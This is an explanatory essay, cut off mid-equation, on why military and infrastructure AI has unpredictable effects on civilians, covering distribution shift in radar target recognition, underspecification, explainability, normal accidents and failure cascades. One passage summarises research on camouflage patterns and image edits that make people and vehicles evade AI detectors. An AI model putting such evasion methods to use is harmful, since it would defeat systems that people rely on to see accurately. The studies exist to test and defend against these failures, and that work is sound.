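# Unpredictable effects of military and infrastructure AI on civilians, and how far they can be prepared for

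## What does it mean for a system's effects on civilians to be unpredictable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that turns data into predictions, recommendations or decisions. Armed forces use it to sift intelligence, propose targets and guide weapons. Companies use it to drive cars, and cities and utilities are starting to use it to control traffic signals, electricity and water. When such a system fails, or works as intended in circumstances its makers did not foresee, civilians can lose their lives, their homes or their water supply. People have long disagreed about how far such effects can be predicted, and diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva have debated the question for weapons for over a decade.

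A loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, circles over an area until it detects the signal of an enemy radar, then dives on it. The crew that launches it knows what kind of target it will hit, but not which radar, when, or whether a family lives next door. A driverless taxi might be programmed to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, a cautious rule for one car at one junction. But if the power fails across much of a city, as it did in San Francisco, hundreds of taxis may apply the rule at once, and perhaps nobody has worked out how that would affect an ambulance's route.

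Nothing has to break in either case.

### The systems in question

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human input. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view, shared by the US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and many campaigners, but argue that it is far too broad. It covers landmines, missile interceptors that navies and armies have owned for decades and, read strictly, even combat dogs and human soldiers. Lundgren and Wood also warn against definitions that settle the argument in advance. If autonomy means that a weapon must keep learning in the field, then almost no autonomous weapon could pass the tests that armies require, and autonomous weapons are unpredictable by definition.

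A decision-support system sorts information and recommends targets or actions, but a person formally makes the decision. That person may defer to the system because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

Among civilian systems, automated vehicles travel around people who never agreed to deal with them, and traffic-signal software indirectly controls the movement of many cars at once. Utility control software opens valves and balances electricity supply, so when it fails, the effect on people is mostly the loss of a service they rely on.

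Treating all these systems as one category causes problems. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) examined military uses one at a time and found that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Face-recognition software raises concerns about ethnic bias and false matches. A program that transcribes intercepted radio traffic raises few concerns about people's appearance, but it may flag a harmless local expression as a threat. The objection that officers hand a life-and-death judgement to a machine applies most strongly to software that recommends targets. For a missile that guides itself only in the last stretch of flight, the main concern is whether it hits the right target. Software that predicts when aircraft need repair has little data on the worst failures, because they tend to destroy the aircraft and its records.

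The same caution applies outside the military, since findings about automation bias among officers don't apply to a driverless taxi. But some criticisms of military systems do apply to civilian ones. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) of work at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), states that all autonomous systems are vulnerable to problems with data. One such problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained a system and the situations it meets in use. Distribution shift can affect both taxis and missiles, though the remedies will differ.

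### Reliable is not the same as predictable

Reliability is how often a system performs its function without failing, averaged over many uses. Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do, or what its use will cause, in a particular situation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists on the difference because of its concern with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to spare civilians as far as its rules demand. (What that law asks of an attacker who cannot foresee the effects is a question for lawyers, and it has its own section.)

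Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses, which is reliable by most standards. Over 10,000 uses, its owner can expect and plan for about ten failures. But if the failures are random, neither the operator nor people nearby can tell whether the next use will fail. Now suppose a second system fails equally often, but only when a low sun shines into its camera. An operator who has noticed this pattern can avoid the failures by not using the system outdoors when the sun is low.

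A machine that fails every time is useless but perfectly predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates the two terms because failure itself can be predictable. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how far one can say what an AI system will do, and they count correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones among those that can be unpredictable.

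*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary driving systems with the same average score, 62.5 per cent. The first system's performance depends on how winding the road is, and the second's depends on fog. Two more depend on both together. The last two succeed and fail in a pattern that no simple formula captures. The average alone gives a passenger no reason to prefer any of the six, but a passenger who knows the road and the weather would choose one of the first four. The practical aim is to find a system's "validity envelope", the paper's term for the conditions under which people can confidently expect it to work. This is close to what engineers mean by operating conditions, which are the places, weather, traffic, adversaries and other circumstances for which they designed and tested a system.

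The paper also puts a number on unpredictability. Take every forecaster in some class, let each assign probabilities to the system's results, and score the forecasts against what happens. The unpredictability is the average error of the best forecaster in the class:

Q = min over forecasts p̂ of E[S(p̂, v)]

Here v is the actual result and S is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). For a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, and the average error is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. More computing cannot remove this error. For a system that always fails, the error is zero, because the best forecast gives failure a probability of 1.

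For the machine that fails at random once in 1,000 uses, the same calculation gives an error of about 0.001. By this measure the machine is highly predictable, since the forecast "it will probably work" is nearly always right. But the severity of the harm is most of what matters to a civilian, and an average of this kind treats a failure to forecast a catastrophe like any other wrong forecast unless the scale used for outcomes accounts for severity.

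### Behaviour, result and aftermath

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) uses the landmine as its standard example of the difference between narrow and broad predictability. A mine may detonate every time something above a certain weight presses on it, so its process is predictable, which is the narrow sense. It is unpredictable in the broad sense, which concerns the outcome, because nobody can tell who will step on it or when. The same is true of the anti-radar weapon. More complex software, and machine learning in particular, can make such systems unpredictable in the narrow sense too.

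The broad sense itself runs together two things, the immediate result and what follows for civilians afterwards. It helps to keep them apart.

| System | Behaviour | Immediate result | Later effect on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radar loitering weapon | Dives on a matching signal | The radar explodes, with whatever stands beside it | Families leave the district |
| Target-recommendation software | Ranks a building as a likely target | An officer approves a strike | The neighbourhood has lost its clinic |
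| Driverless taxi | Stops at a dark signal | Cars back up behind it | An ambulance arrives late |
| Electricity control software | Disconnects a district to protect a line | The lights go out | Water pumps stop and taps run dry |

Someone may predict one column well and the next badly. The engineer who wrote the taxi's rule can be certain that the taxi will stop but not know what will happen to the ambulance. In a case such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, it helps to ask which column was in doubt before asking whether anyone could have foreseen the deaths.

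The right-hand column is the hardest to predict because so much of it depends on things outside the system. One is a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one triggers others, as when a power cut stops the pumps. Cascades are worse under tight coupling, where the links between parts of a system are so fast or rigid that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Much also depends on the fallback, which is what a system or its operator does when normal operation fails, such as stopping, handing over to a person or switching to manual control. A fallback can also cause harm. The ICRC points out that stopping a car immediately is dangerous at speed on a busy highway.

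The debate about weapons draws similar distinctions. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of Holland Michel's study *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), pointed to "significant ambiguity" over what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. One useful division is between technical and operational predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system will perform in use as it did in tests, and distribution shift is a common reason why it may not. Operational predictability is whether anyone can anticipate the system's individual actions where it is deployed. A system can easily be predictable in the first sense but not the second. The anti-radar weapon may match its test results exactly and still strike at a time and place its crew could not have predicted.

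### Predictable to whom?

Spazian and colleagues, drawing on that study, add that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable. It depends on how well the people concerned understand the system and on the system's environment.

The same event can surprise one person and be obvious to another, because they know different things. The designer of a driverless taxi has the code and the test records but doesn't know about tomorrow's roadworks. The remote operator can watch the car but may not know why it has stopped. An ambulance dispatcher knows which roads matter at rush hour but may well never have heard of the rule about dark traffic signals. In war, a commander knows the plan of attack, while a resident knows that a clinic moved in beside the radar last month but has no way to tell him. When people say that nobody could have foreseen an event, sometimes someone like the dispatcher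 could have, but nobody asked.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formally defines unpredictability relative to a class of forecasters and their budget of data, time and computing power. Some things look random until forecasters find the pattern with a better method. The paper holds that liability should depend on whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, not on whether the designers did. This demanding standard would not excuse designers for failing to look, but it leaves open how much looking is reasonable.

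Predictability also depends on how detailed the prediction must be and what period it must cover. An analyst may be confident that a list of 1,000 recommended targets contains some mistakes without knowing which houses were listed wrongly. That knowledge helps someone deciding whether to adopt the software, but not a family in one of the houses. Emergency services usually need a level of detail between these two. They don't need a forecast for every taxi, but they need to know whether the main road to the hospital could be blocked within the hour.

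### Odds, missing odds and events nobody listed

Some risks have known odds. A utility that has recorded a valve opening a million times can state how often it jams, but not which opening will fail. For other risks, people can identify the danger but have no sound basis for estimating its probability. An enemy may learn to imitate the signal that a weapon uses to find its targets, for example. Past frequencies help little in predicting how often this will happen, because it depends on an opponent who has every reason to keep the answer secret. The one-in-1,000 figure from a machine's tests becomes a risk of this second kind once someone moves the machine to a place where the tests no longer apply.

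Other events are unpredictable because nobody thought to list them. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) rightly warns against expecting benchmarks to catch every problem, since "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". But an event with a new cause may still have familiar effects. A hospital that loses electricity faces much the same problems whether a storm or software caused the outage.

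A later UNIDIR study, Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), falls between these cases. It examines failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. One can be sure that an autonomous system will fail at some point without knowing how or when. In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, Holland Michel went further and called autonomous systems "unique" among complex weapons in how varied and unforeseeable their failures are. "Unique" seems too strong, given what the landmine can do without software. But Spazian and colleagues describe a real practical problem. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a fault that nobody could specifically anticipate, yet knowing that all such systems fail may itself be a reason to anticipate harm.

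### Compared with what?

People and older machines are unpredictable too. Drivers fall asleep, soldiers panic, and, as the ICRC notes, older supervised air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off. Showing that an AI system is unpredictable therefore proves little. A fair assessment compares it with the people or machines that would otherwise do the same task in the same conditions, and counts the same harms for each.

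On that comparison, AI may do better. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from an American defence research organisation, concluded that the usual fears overlook that armies use weapons within a larger process that has other checks, and that the feared dangers posed little risk to civilians. That judgement predates the recent wars and needs testing against them. In a 2025 submission to the UN, UNIDIR said that responsible use of military AI could reduce harm, but warned that flawed data could lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes.

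Comparing averages can miss whether failures happen together. Imagine 1,000 human drivers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance on any day of stalling in the middle of a junction. About one of them stalls each day, and a tow truck deals with it. Now imagine 1,000 driverless cars with a shared flaw that stalls all of them on the same morning, one day in 1,000. The average is still one stalled car a day, but a city that copes easily with one may have no plan for 1,000 at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units or safeguards fail at the same time because they share a flaw or an input. People can fail this way too, since a whole army can act on one wrong map, but copies of the same software have exactly the same flaws.

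## Why do trained systems behave in ways their designers did not foresee?

Engineers train a modern target-recognition model on examples instead of writing rules for telling a tank from a lorry. They collect thousands of images, label each one with the vehicle it shows, and run a training program. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into an answer, until the answers match most of the labels. The engineers then test the model on images held back from training. If the score is high enough, the model goes into a drone or a command centre. Any of these stages can introduce behaviour the engineers did not foresee, without lowering the test score.

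### What the training images leave out

The simplest cause is a gap in the training data. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained mostly on images of desert terrain, which may struggle in jungle. The US military grades new equipment on a nine-step readiness scale. Browne and Bailey write that a model could reach the seventh step, a prototype in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

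Some gaps in training data, such as missing viewing angles, are much harder to notice than a lack of jungle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from four downward angles. Each network was trained on the same number of images, but the angles differed between networks. On average, the networks named the right vehicle 57 per cent of the time when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away.

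A real armed force's reference library would have gaps, so Shaya imitated one that did. Thirty vehicle types appeared in training at two angles, 45 degrees apart, and the other ten at only one. At the angle where those ten were missing, the network recognised them 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had training images at that angle. It labelled about 90 per cent of their images as one of the thirty well-covered types, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. Apparently the network had learned to treat the look of the angle as a clue to the vehicle's identity. It scored 69 per cent on the thirty, so a user would have thought it fairly competent.

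Shaya calls these wrong answers confident. The experiment did not measure confidence, but an operator would see the name of a known vehicle and nothing to suggest doubt. If the well-covered types were military and the missing ones civilian, the system could mislabel a farm truck as a rocket launcher in the same way. This failure is avoidable because the operator always knows the angle of the radar. Software can compare that angle with those in the library and, as Shaya recommends, pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

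### A score in place of an aim

Designers train a system to raise a score that a computer can calculate, but what they want is usually harder to calculate. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgeons' ink marks. The surgeons had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so using them improved the model's score. The marks are no help in diagnosing a patient whom no doctor has examined yet.

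Radar researchers have documented the same problem. For more than 25 years their main benchmark has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. Shaya's network scored 99.1 per cent on it. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the narrow frame of ground that was left. It still scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

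Specialists had known since 2004 that systems trained to recognise vehicles in radar images can rely on the background. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured this reliance with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They used it to divide credit for a network's result among the vehicle, its shadow and the background, based on a weighted average of what each region contributes alone and what it adds to the others. Across eight networks, the background accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the credit, and the 50 per cent figure came from the network with the highest test accuracy. All the vehicles had stood on flat grassland, but the height and moisture of the grass affect a radar image. The contrast between vehicle and ground varied by vehicle type in much the same way in the training and test sets,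 so the background could help a network identify vehicles in both.

A recognition score also leaves out civilians. The philosopher Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them. Even when nothing malfunctions, it takes no account of who is standing nearby. A plain accuracy score counts mistaking a bus for a tank the same as mistaking one type of tank for another. Designers can penalize the first error more heavily, but only if they think to do so.

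Browne and Bailey would require military systems to pass an "alignment" check of whether their objectives and behaviour match what their commanders intend. A loitering weapon, for instance, should respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, and testers should try to provoke it into breaking them. Browne and Bailey accept that such tests will miss some failures, and that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement.

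### Equal scores, different models

Even with good data and a sensible score, training can produce different models that do equally well on the test, because it usually starts from random parameters. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting point. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and their ordinary scores did little to predict which copies would do best. Two copies typically disagreed on about a quarter of the ordinary photographs of certain objects, and on about half when the same kinds of object appeared in unusual settings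 and positions.

Shortcuts such as the ink are one source of faults, but identically trained models can also differ in their faults, so engineers who find a fault in one cannot assume that the other has it. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two versions that behaved almost identically on images from four familiar types of camera behaved quite differently on images from a fifth. Test results therefore apply only to the particular model that engineers tested. An army that retrains its model on fresh images and gets the same score as before may know little about how the new model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

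The networks in that study are old, but the problem remains. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes models that are nearly equal in accuracy but get different cases wrong. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show how variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

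*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes ways to reduce disagreement between similarly accurate models by correcting outliers and local biases and reconciling pairs of models that disagree. These methods reduced disagreement on several datasets while keeping accuracy competitive. But fifty networks can agree and still be wrong if they all rely on the same misleading cue, such as grass in the background of a photo.

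### A new place and an opponent

Distribution shift turns these hidden differences into errors. In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on images of vehicles parked on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles in a factory area, a town and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new ones. A second network, trained and tested on images with everything but the vehicle blanked out, reached 30.8 per cent on the new scenes, so the ground that had helped the first network in the training scenes lowered its accuracy in the new ones. The background accounts for only part of the drop, since 30.8 per cent is still far below 96.8.

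A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8 per cent, and on the standard tests it relied on the background even more. These findings come from a single-author preprint and concern benchmark images, not weapons in service, but the makers of the dataset had obtained similarly poor results, between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent. Any specialist would have expected some loss of accuracy in a new place, but could not have told from the score of 96.8 per cent how large it would be.

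Besides terrain and weather, detection systems face enemies who deliberately try to fool them. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns designed to hide people from drones and reports that they significantly lowered detection rates for several detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) takes a similar approach to vehicles, restyling them to match their surroundings and deceive detection software. A decoy does the opposite, presenting the features of a target where there is none. An army may respond to camouflage by making its detector more sensitive, which would catch more disguised vehicles but probably also flag more ordinary ones, some with civilians inside.

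### Knowing every parameter

Engineers would catch many of these problems early if they could look inside a model and see what it will do. They have all its parameters, which numbered between 300,000 and 28 million in each of the eight networks that Li and colleagues examined. They can also run the model on any image and follow every multiplication. But they have no short description of the model, such as "it answers 'tank' when there is a turret", that would predict its answers on images nobody has tried. There is usually no single parameter for turrets. Each parameter's effect depends on the others, and the same parameters affect how the model classifies tanks, buses and empty fields.

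There are too many possible images to test them all. Even a small grey image of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256^16,384 possible versions, a number more than 39,000 digits long.

People call a model opaque, or a "black box", when no one can explain its outputs in a way that a person could understand and apply to the next case. Browne and Bailey write that tracing how an input leads to an output can be functionally impossible, even though the computer performs every step each time it runs the model.

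Opacity is easily confused with a lack of operational predictability. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone mapping unfamiliar tunnels, where its operators cannot say exactly what it will do. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and of simple software that always gives the same output for the same input. He argues that people should ask whether they can predict what a system will do in a given situation. Opacity makes that harder, but even the operators of a perfectly transparent machine would not know what the tunnels contain.

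### Do explanations help?

Some engineers try to address opacity with tools that explain a model's answers. One common tool, the heat map, colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the result. According to Wood's 2024 paper, the ICRC and the US Department of Defense name explainability as a factor in the responsible development and use of such systems.

Wood thinks explainability matters little to the soldiers who use autonomous weapons. Many of the weapons now in service contain no AI. An anti-radar missile homes in on a signal, and the guns that defend ships against missiles rely mainly on an object's speed and heading. Their crews need to know when the weapon works, which they can learn without knowing why. More advanced weapons may be opaque, but if one operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. An explanation written beforehand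 would either be too long to read or leave out some of the situations the weapon might encounter. Where a person does supervise, there may be only seconds to decide, which is too little time to read a full explanation, and a short one may omit the factor that matters.

Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of a dog photograph with two nearly identical heat maps. One supposedly shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky, and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

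Wood accepts that explanations help designers and people who investigate faults, and the radar research supports him. In an earlier study that Shaya cites, heat maps showed that a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. However, Shaya's own test required only a blanked-out image and a second training run, without any need to examine the network's workings.

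The case against explanation depends heavily on time pressure, so it is weaker for decision-support software. An officer who reviews a building recommended as a target hours before a strike may have time to ask what evidence the recommendation was based on and check it. Investigators will want the same information if the strike kills the wrong people.

Wood (2026) proposes another basis for trust. He argues that opaque systems have "a degree of necessary unpredictability", because nobody can be completely confident how they will behave in a particular deployment. But soldiers have long worked with dogs, which are also opaque. A dog's handler cannot explain how its brain works but has watched it train, knows what upsets it and decides when to let it off the lead. Wood wants the people in charge of AI systems to act as handlers who take part in training, try to trick or break the system, go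 with it on deployment and help with repairs afterwards. They would also have a duty to stop a strike, and would be responsible for the outcome if they didn't.

This seems a sensible way to run a unit, and it makes clear who is responsible. It is less clear that it would make the systems more predictable, because Wood supports the idea with argument rather than a trial. Wood notes that people do not always predict even familiar pets accurately, and that some technical knowledge is also needed. Unlike dogs, machines are networked, so one error can spread to many of them at once.

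The experiments on underspecification and distribution shift suggest that a handler's experience with a system in one environment may be a poor guide to its behavior in another. A handler who had spent months with Shaya's network on sandstone would have seen it succeed 97 times in 100, yet the same network fails most of the time in a town. Wood would have handlers expect trouble in new environments, but they still would not know what kind. If engineers retrain the system, the handler is in some respects working with a new one.

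### Is some unpredictability unavoidable?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes the more sweeping claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person. Yampolskiy sees a milder version of this in the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers knew it would try to win but could not say which move it would make.

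Yampolskiy's proof is not convincing as it stands. Even a poor chess player can find a chess program's move by running a copy of the program from the same position. Yampolskiy might answer that this is running the program, not predicting it, and he does cite older results about what anyone can know about a program without running it.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checker can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever. If the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no such checker can exist. In 1953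 H. G. Rice extended the result to every yes-or-no question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for every program.

Both theorems are correct, but they only rule out a method that works for *all* programs, including ones that can run forever with unlimited memory. A typical target-recognition network carries out a fixed number of calculations and stops. It accepts a finite number of possible images, so in principle someone could check its answer to each one. The number of images has 39,000 digits, which makes checking them one by one impractical, but mathematics can reduce the amount of computation needed.

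Engineers can prove, for some networks, that no change to a given image below a certain size will alter the answer. The proof covers a vast number of altered images without testing each one. But a network that does well by this measure on one set of images may not do well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined whether the random seeds that produced the best networks on one set of test images also did well on a second. For handwritten digits they did, with a correlation of at least 96.6 per cent between results on the two sets. For a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1 per cent. These proofs also cover only small changes to images the engineers already have, so they give little assurance about how a system will behave in a town it has no images of.

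It is also hard to prove that a network will never mistake a bus for a tank, because nobody can mathematically define everything that counts as a bus. Engineers can provide some other guarantees, for example by placing the network inside a small conventional program that blocks any attack outside a fixed boundary, and then verifying that program. This protects people beyond the boundary, provided that someone has drawn it correctly and the weapon's navigation is accurate.

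Yampolskiy concedes that people can still make statistical predictions that are better than chance, which matters more for civilians than his proof does. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated systems whose large-scale behaviour is predictable even though nobody can work out the details without running them. Similarly, a chess player may be unable to predict Deep Blue's next move and still be quite sure of losing. The same kind of forecast is possible for the radar network. A commander who knows that a drone will view a town from 45 degrees outside its reference images can expect it to misname most of the vehicles missing from its library at that angle. The commander can decide to keep the drone on the ground without knowing which vehicles it would misname.

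## How can systems that each work as designed cause harm together?

In some accidents, several machines, or a machine and its crew, do roughly what they should, but their combined actions cause harm. Grounding an unreliable drone would not prevent such an accident, because no single fault causes it. Researchers have debated these accidents since the 1980s, mostly in nuclear plants and aircraft, and they disagree about whether anyone can prevent an accident that nobody has imagined.

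### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow called such accidents "normal accidents" in his 1984 book of that name. He meant that some systems will have them sooner or later because of how their parts connect, however careful the staff are, even if they happen rarely.

Perrow's theory has two variables, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a chemical plant, for example, a leak may drip onto the wiring of a separate machine, whereas a jam at one station of an assembly line stops the next for a reason everybody can see. Tight coupling means that the system has no slack to absorb such surprises. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, because escaping water reaches the valley whatever anyone does, while a university is complex but loosely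 coupled, because a cancelled lecture can wait a week. Perrow expected normal accidents only in systems high in both, such as nuclear plants.

His main case was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for an American defence think tank, describes how it happened. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as it should, but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators took eight minutes to find the closed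 valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion. Each fault was minor and preventable.

Perrow also doubted that any style of management could cope with unexpected interactions and tight coupling at once. Staff on the spot must be free to improvise when parts of a system interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling leaves no time to confer, so they must also carry out fixed procedures immediately. An organisation that trains its staff for one will be worse at the other.

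An "inevitable" accident may still be a long way off. If a reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, an accident is inevitable in the long run, but the average wait is 10,000 years. For a fleet of 400 such reactors, the average wait is 25 years. Perrow's theory gives no way to calculate this chance, and his critics have complained that the theory is hard to test because people tend to notice how complex a system was after it has failed.

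### Can organisations or engineers prevent them?

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants ran hazardous, complicated operations with very few serious accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations and looked for what they had in common. Staff trained constantly and checked each other's work, and managers rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. Authority shifted with the situation. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during landings even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can wave off an aircraft. This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the same crew follows orders in routine work and improvises in an emergency.

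The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seems to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long list of near misses, some of which began with safety equipment. Another reason for caution about new military AI is that a unit with a new targeting program lacks the experience of a carrier's crew, which practises the same landings thousands of times and learns from small errors.

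Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen without any part failing, which she thinks much of the debate overlooks. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in the landing legs sent a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated it as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Such sensors were known to produce these signals. On this account, the legs, sensors and software all behaved as their specifications allowed, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the loss.

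Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person, a program or a regulator, acts on a model of the system's state. Accidents happen when that model is wrong or when nobody is responsible for enforcing some limit. Her method starts with the harms to avoid and works backwards. For each command in the system, analysts ask how harm could result if a controller failed to give it, gave it in the wrong circumstances, gave it too early or too late, stopped it too soon or let it run too long. They then look for what could cause each of these errors and design against it.

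A Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq shows the kind of problem the method can find. On 2 April 2003 the American battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, probably an artefact of radar interference. According to Scharre, the operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but because it was in automatic-fire mode, this made it fire. The missile hit a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it hit the plane. Even without foreseeing the interference, someone could have noticed that the "ready" command might do more than the crew intended, probably just by asking when the command could be dangerous.

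In reply to the Berkeley group, Leveson and three colleagues argued in 2009 that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, by keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to have time to correct a mistake. If that is right, it supports Perrow's diagnosis but weakens the case for his pessimism, because engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Leveson's method still depends on people thinking of the right harms, and studies of it have mostly counted the hazards that analysts find rather than any accidents it prevented, which are harder to count. But harms are far fewer than causes, and a city can list what it doesn't want stalled robotaxis to block without knowing why they might stall.

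### How far a failure spreads

Loosening the coupling matters because of the arithmetic of cascades. Suppose each failure triggers R others on average. One failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

| R | Expected total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 50 |
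| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite total |

In a real system where R is 1 or more, a cascade may die out by chance. Otherwise, it continues until there is nothing left to fail or something changes R.

A small error in estimating R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, hardly matters when R is low. An engineer who estimates R at 0.50 when the true value is 0.51 will expect an average of 2 failures in total instead of 2.04. Near 1, the same error makes the forecast badly wrong. If the estimate is 0.98 and the true value is 0.99, the engineer will expect 50 failures when the true average is 100. If the true value is 1.01, the calculation has no finite average, because failures can keep multiplying.

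Records seldom contain enough failures to estimate R precisely. If the number of failures each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events, an estimate of R near 1 from 100 recorded failures has a standard error of about 0.1. When the measured value is 0.9, the true value could easily be 0.8, which means an average cascade of 5 failures, or 1.0, which means the average has no limit. Narrowing the error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 recorded failures. The average cascade size is also misleading. Under the same assumption, with R at 0.99, more than half of all cascades end after three failures or fewer, and a few enormous ones bring the average up to 100. An operator could watch dozens of small incidents and reasonably but wrongly conclude that faults in this system stay small.

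R also changes with the state of the system, because each failure can leave the remaining parts with more work or less support. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models one version of this. For example, a network of power stations may be controlled by a network of computers, with each station and one particular computer depending on each other. If some stations fail at random, their partner computers stop. This breaks up the computer network, and any computer cut off from that network's largest connected part stops too. The partner stations of those computers then fail, which breaks up the power network further. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until no more stations or computers fail.

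For networks with randomly placed links, the outcome follows from a short equation. Let p be the share of stations that survive the first blow, k the average number of links per station or computer, and P the share still working at the end. In a single network, a station works if it survived and has a link to the main cluster:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

In the coupled pair, the station's partner needs a link to the main cluster of its own network as well, so the bracket is squared:

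P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

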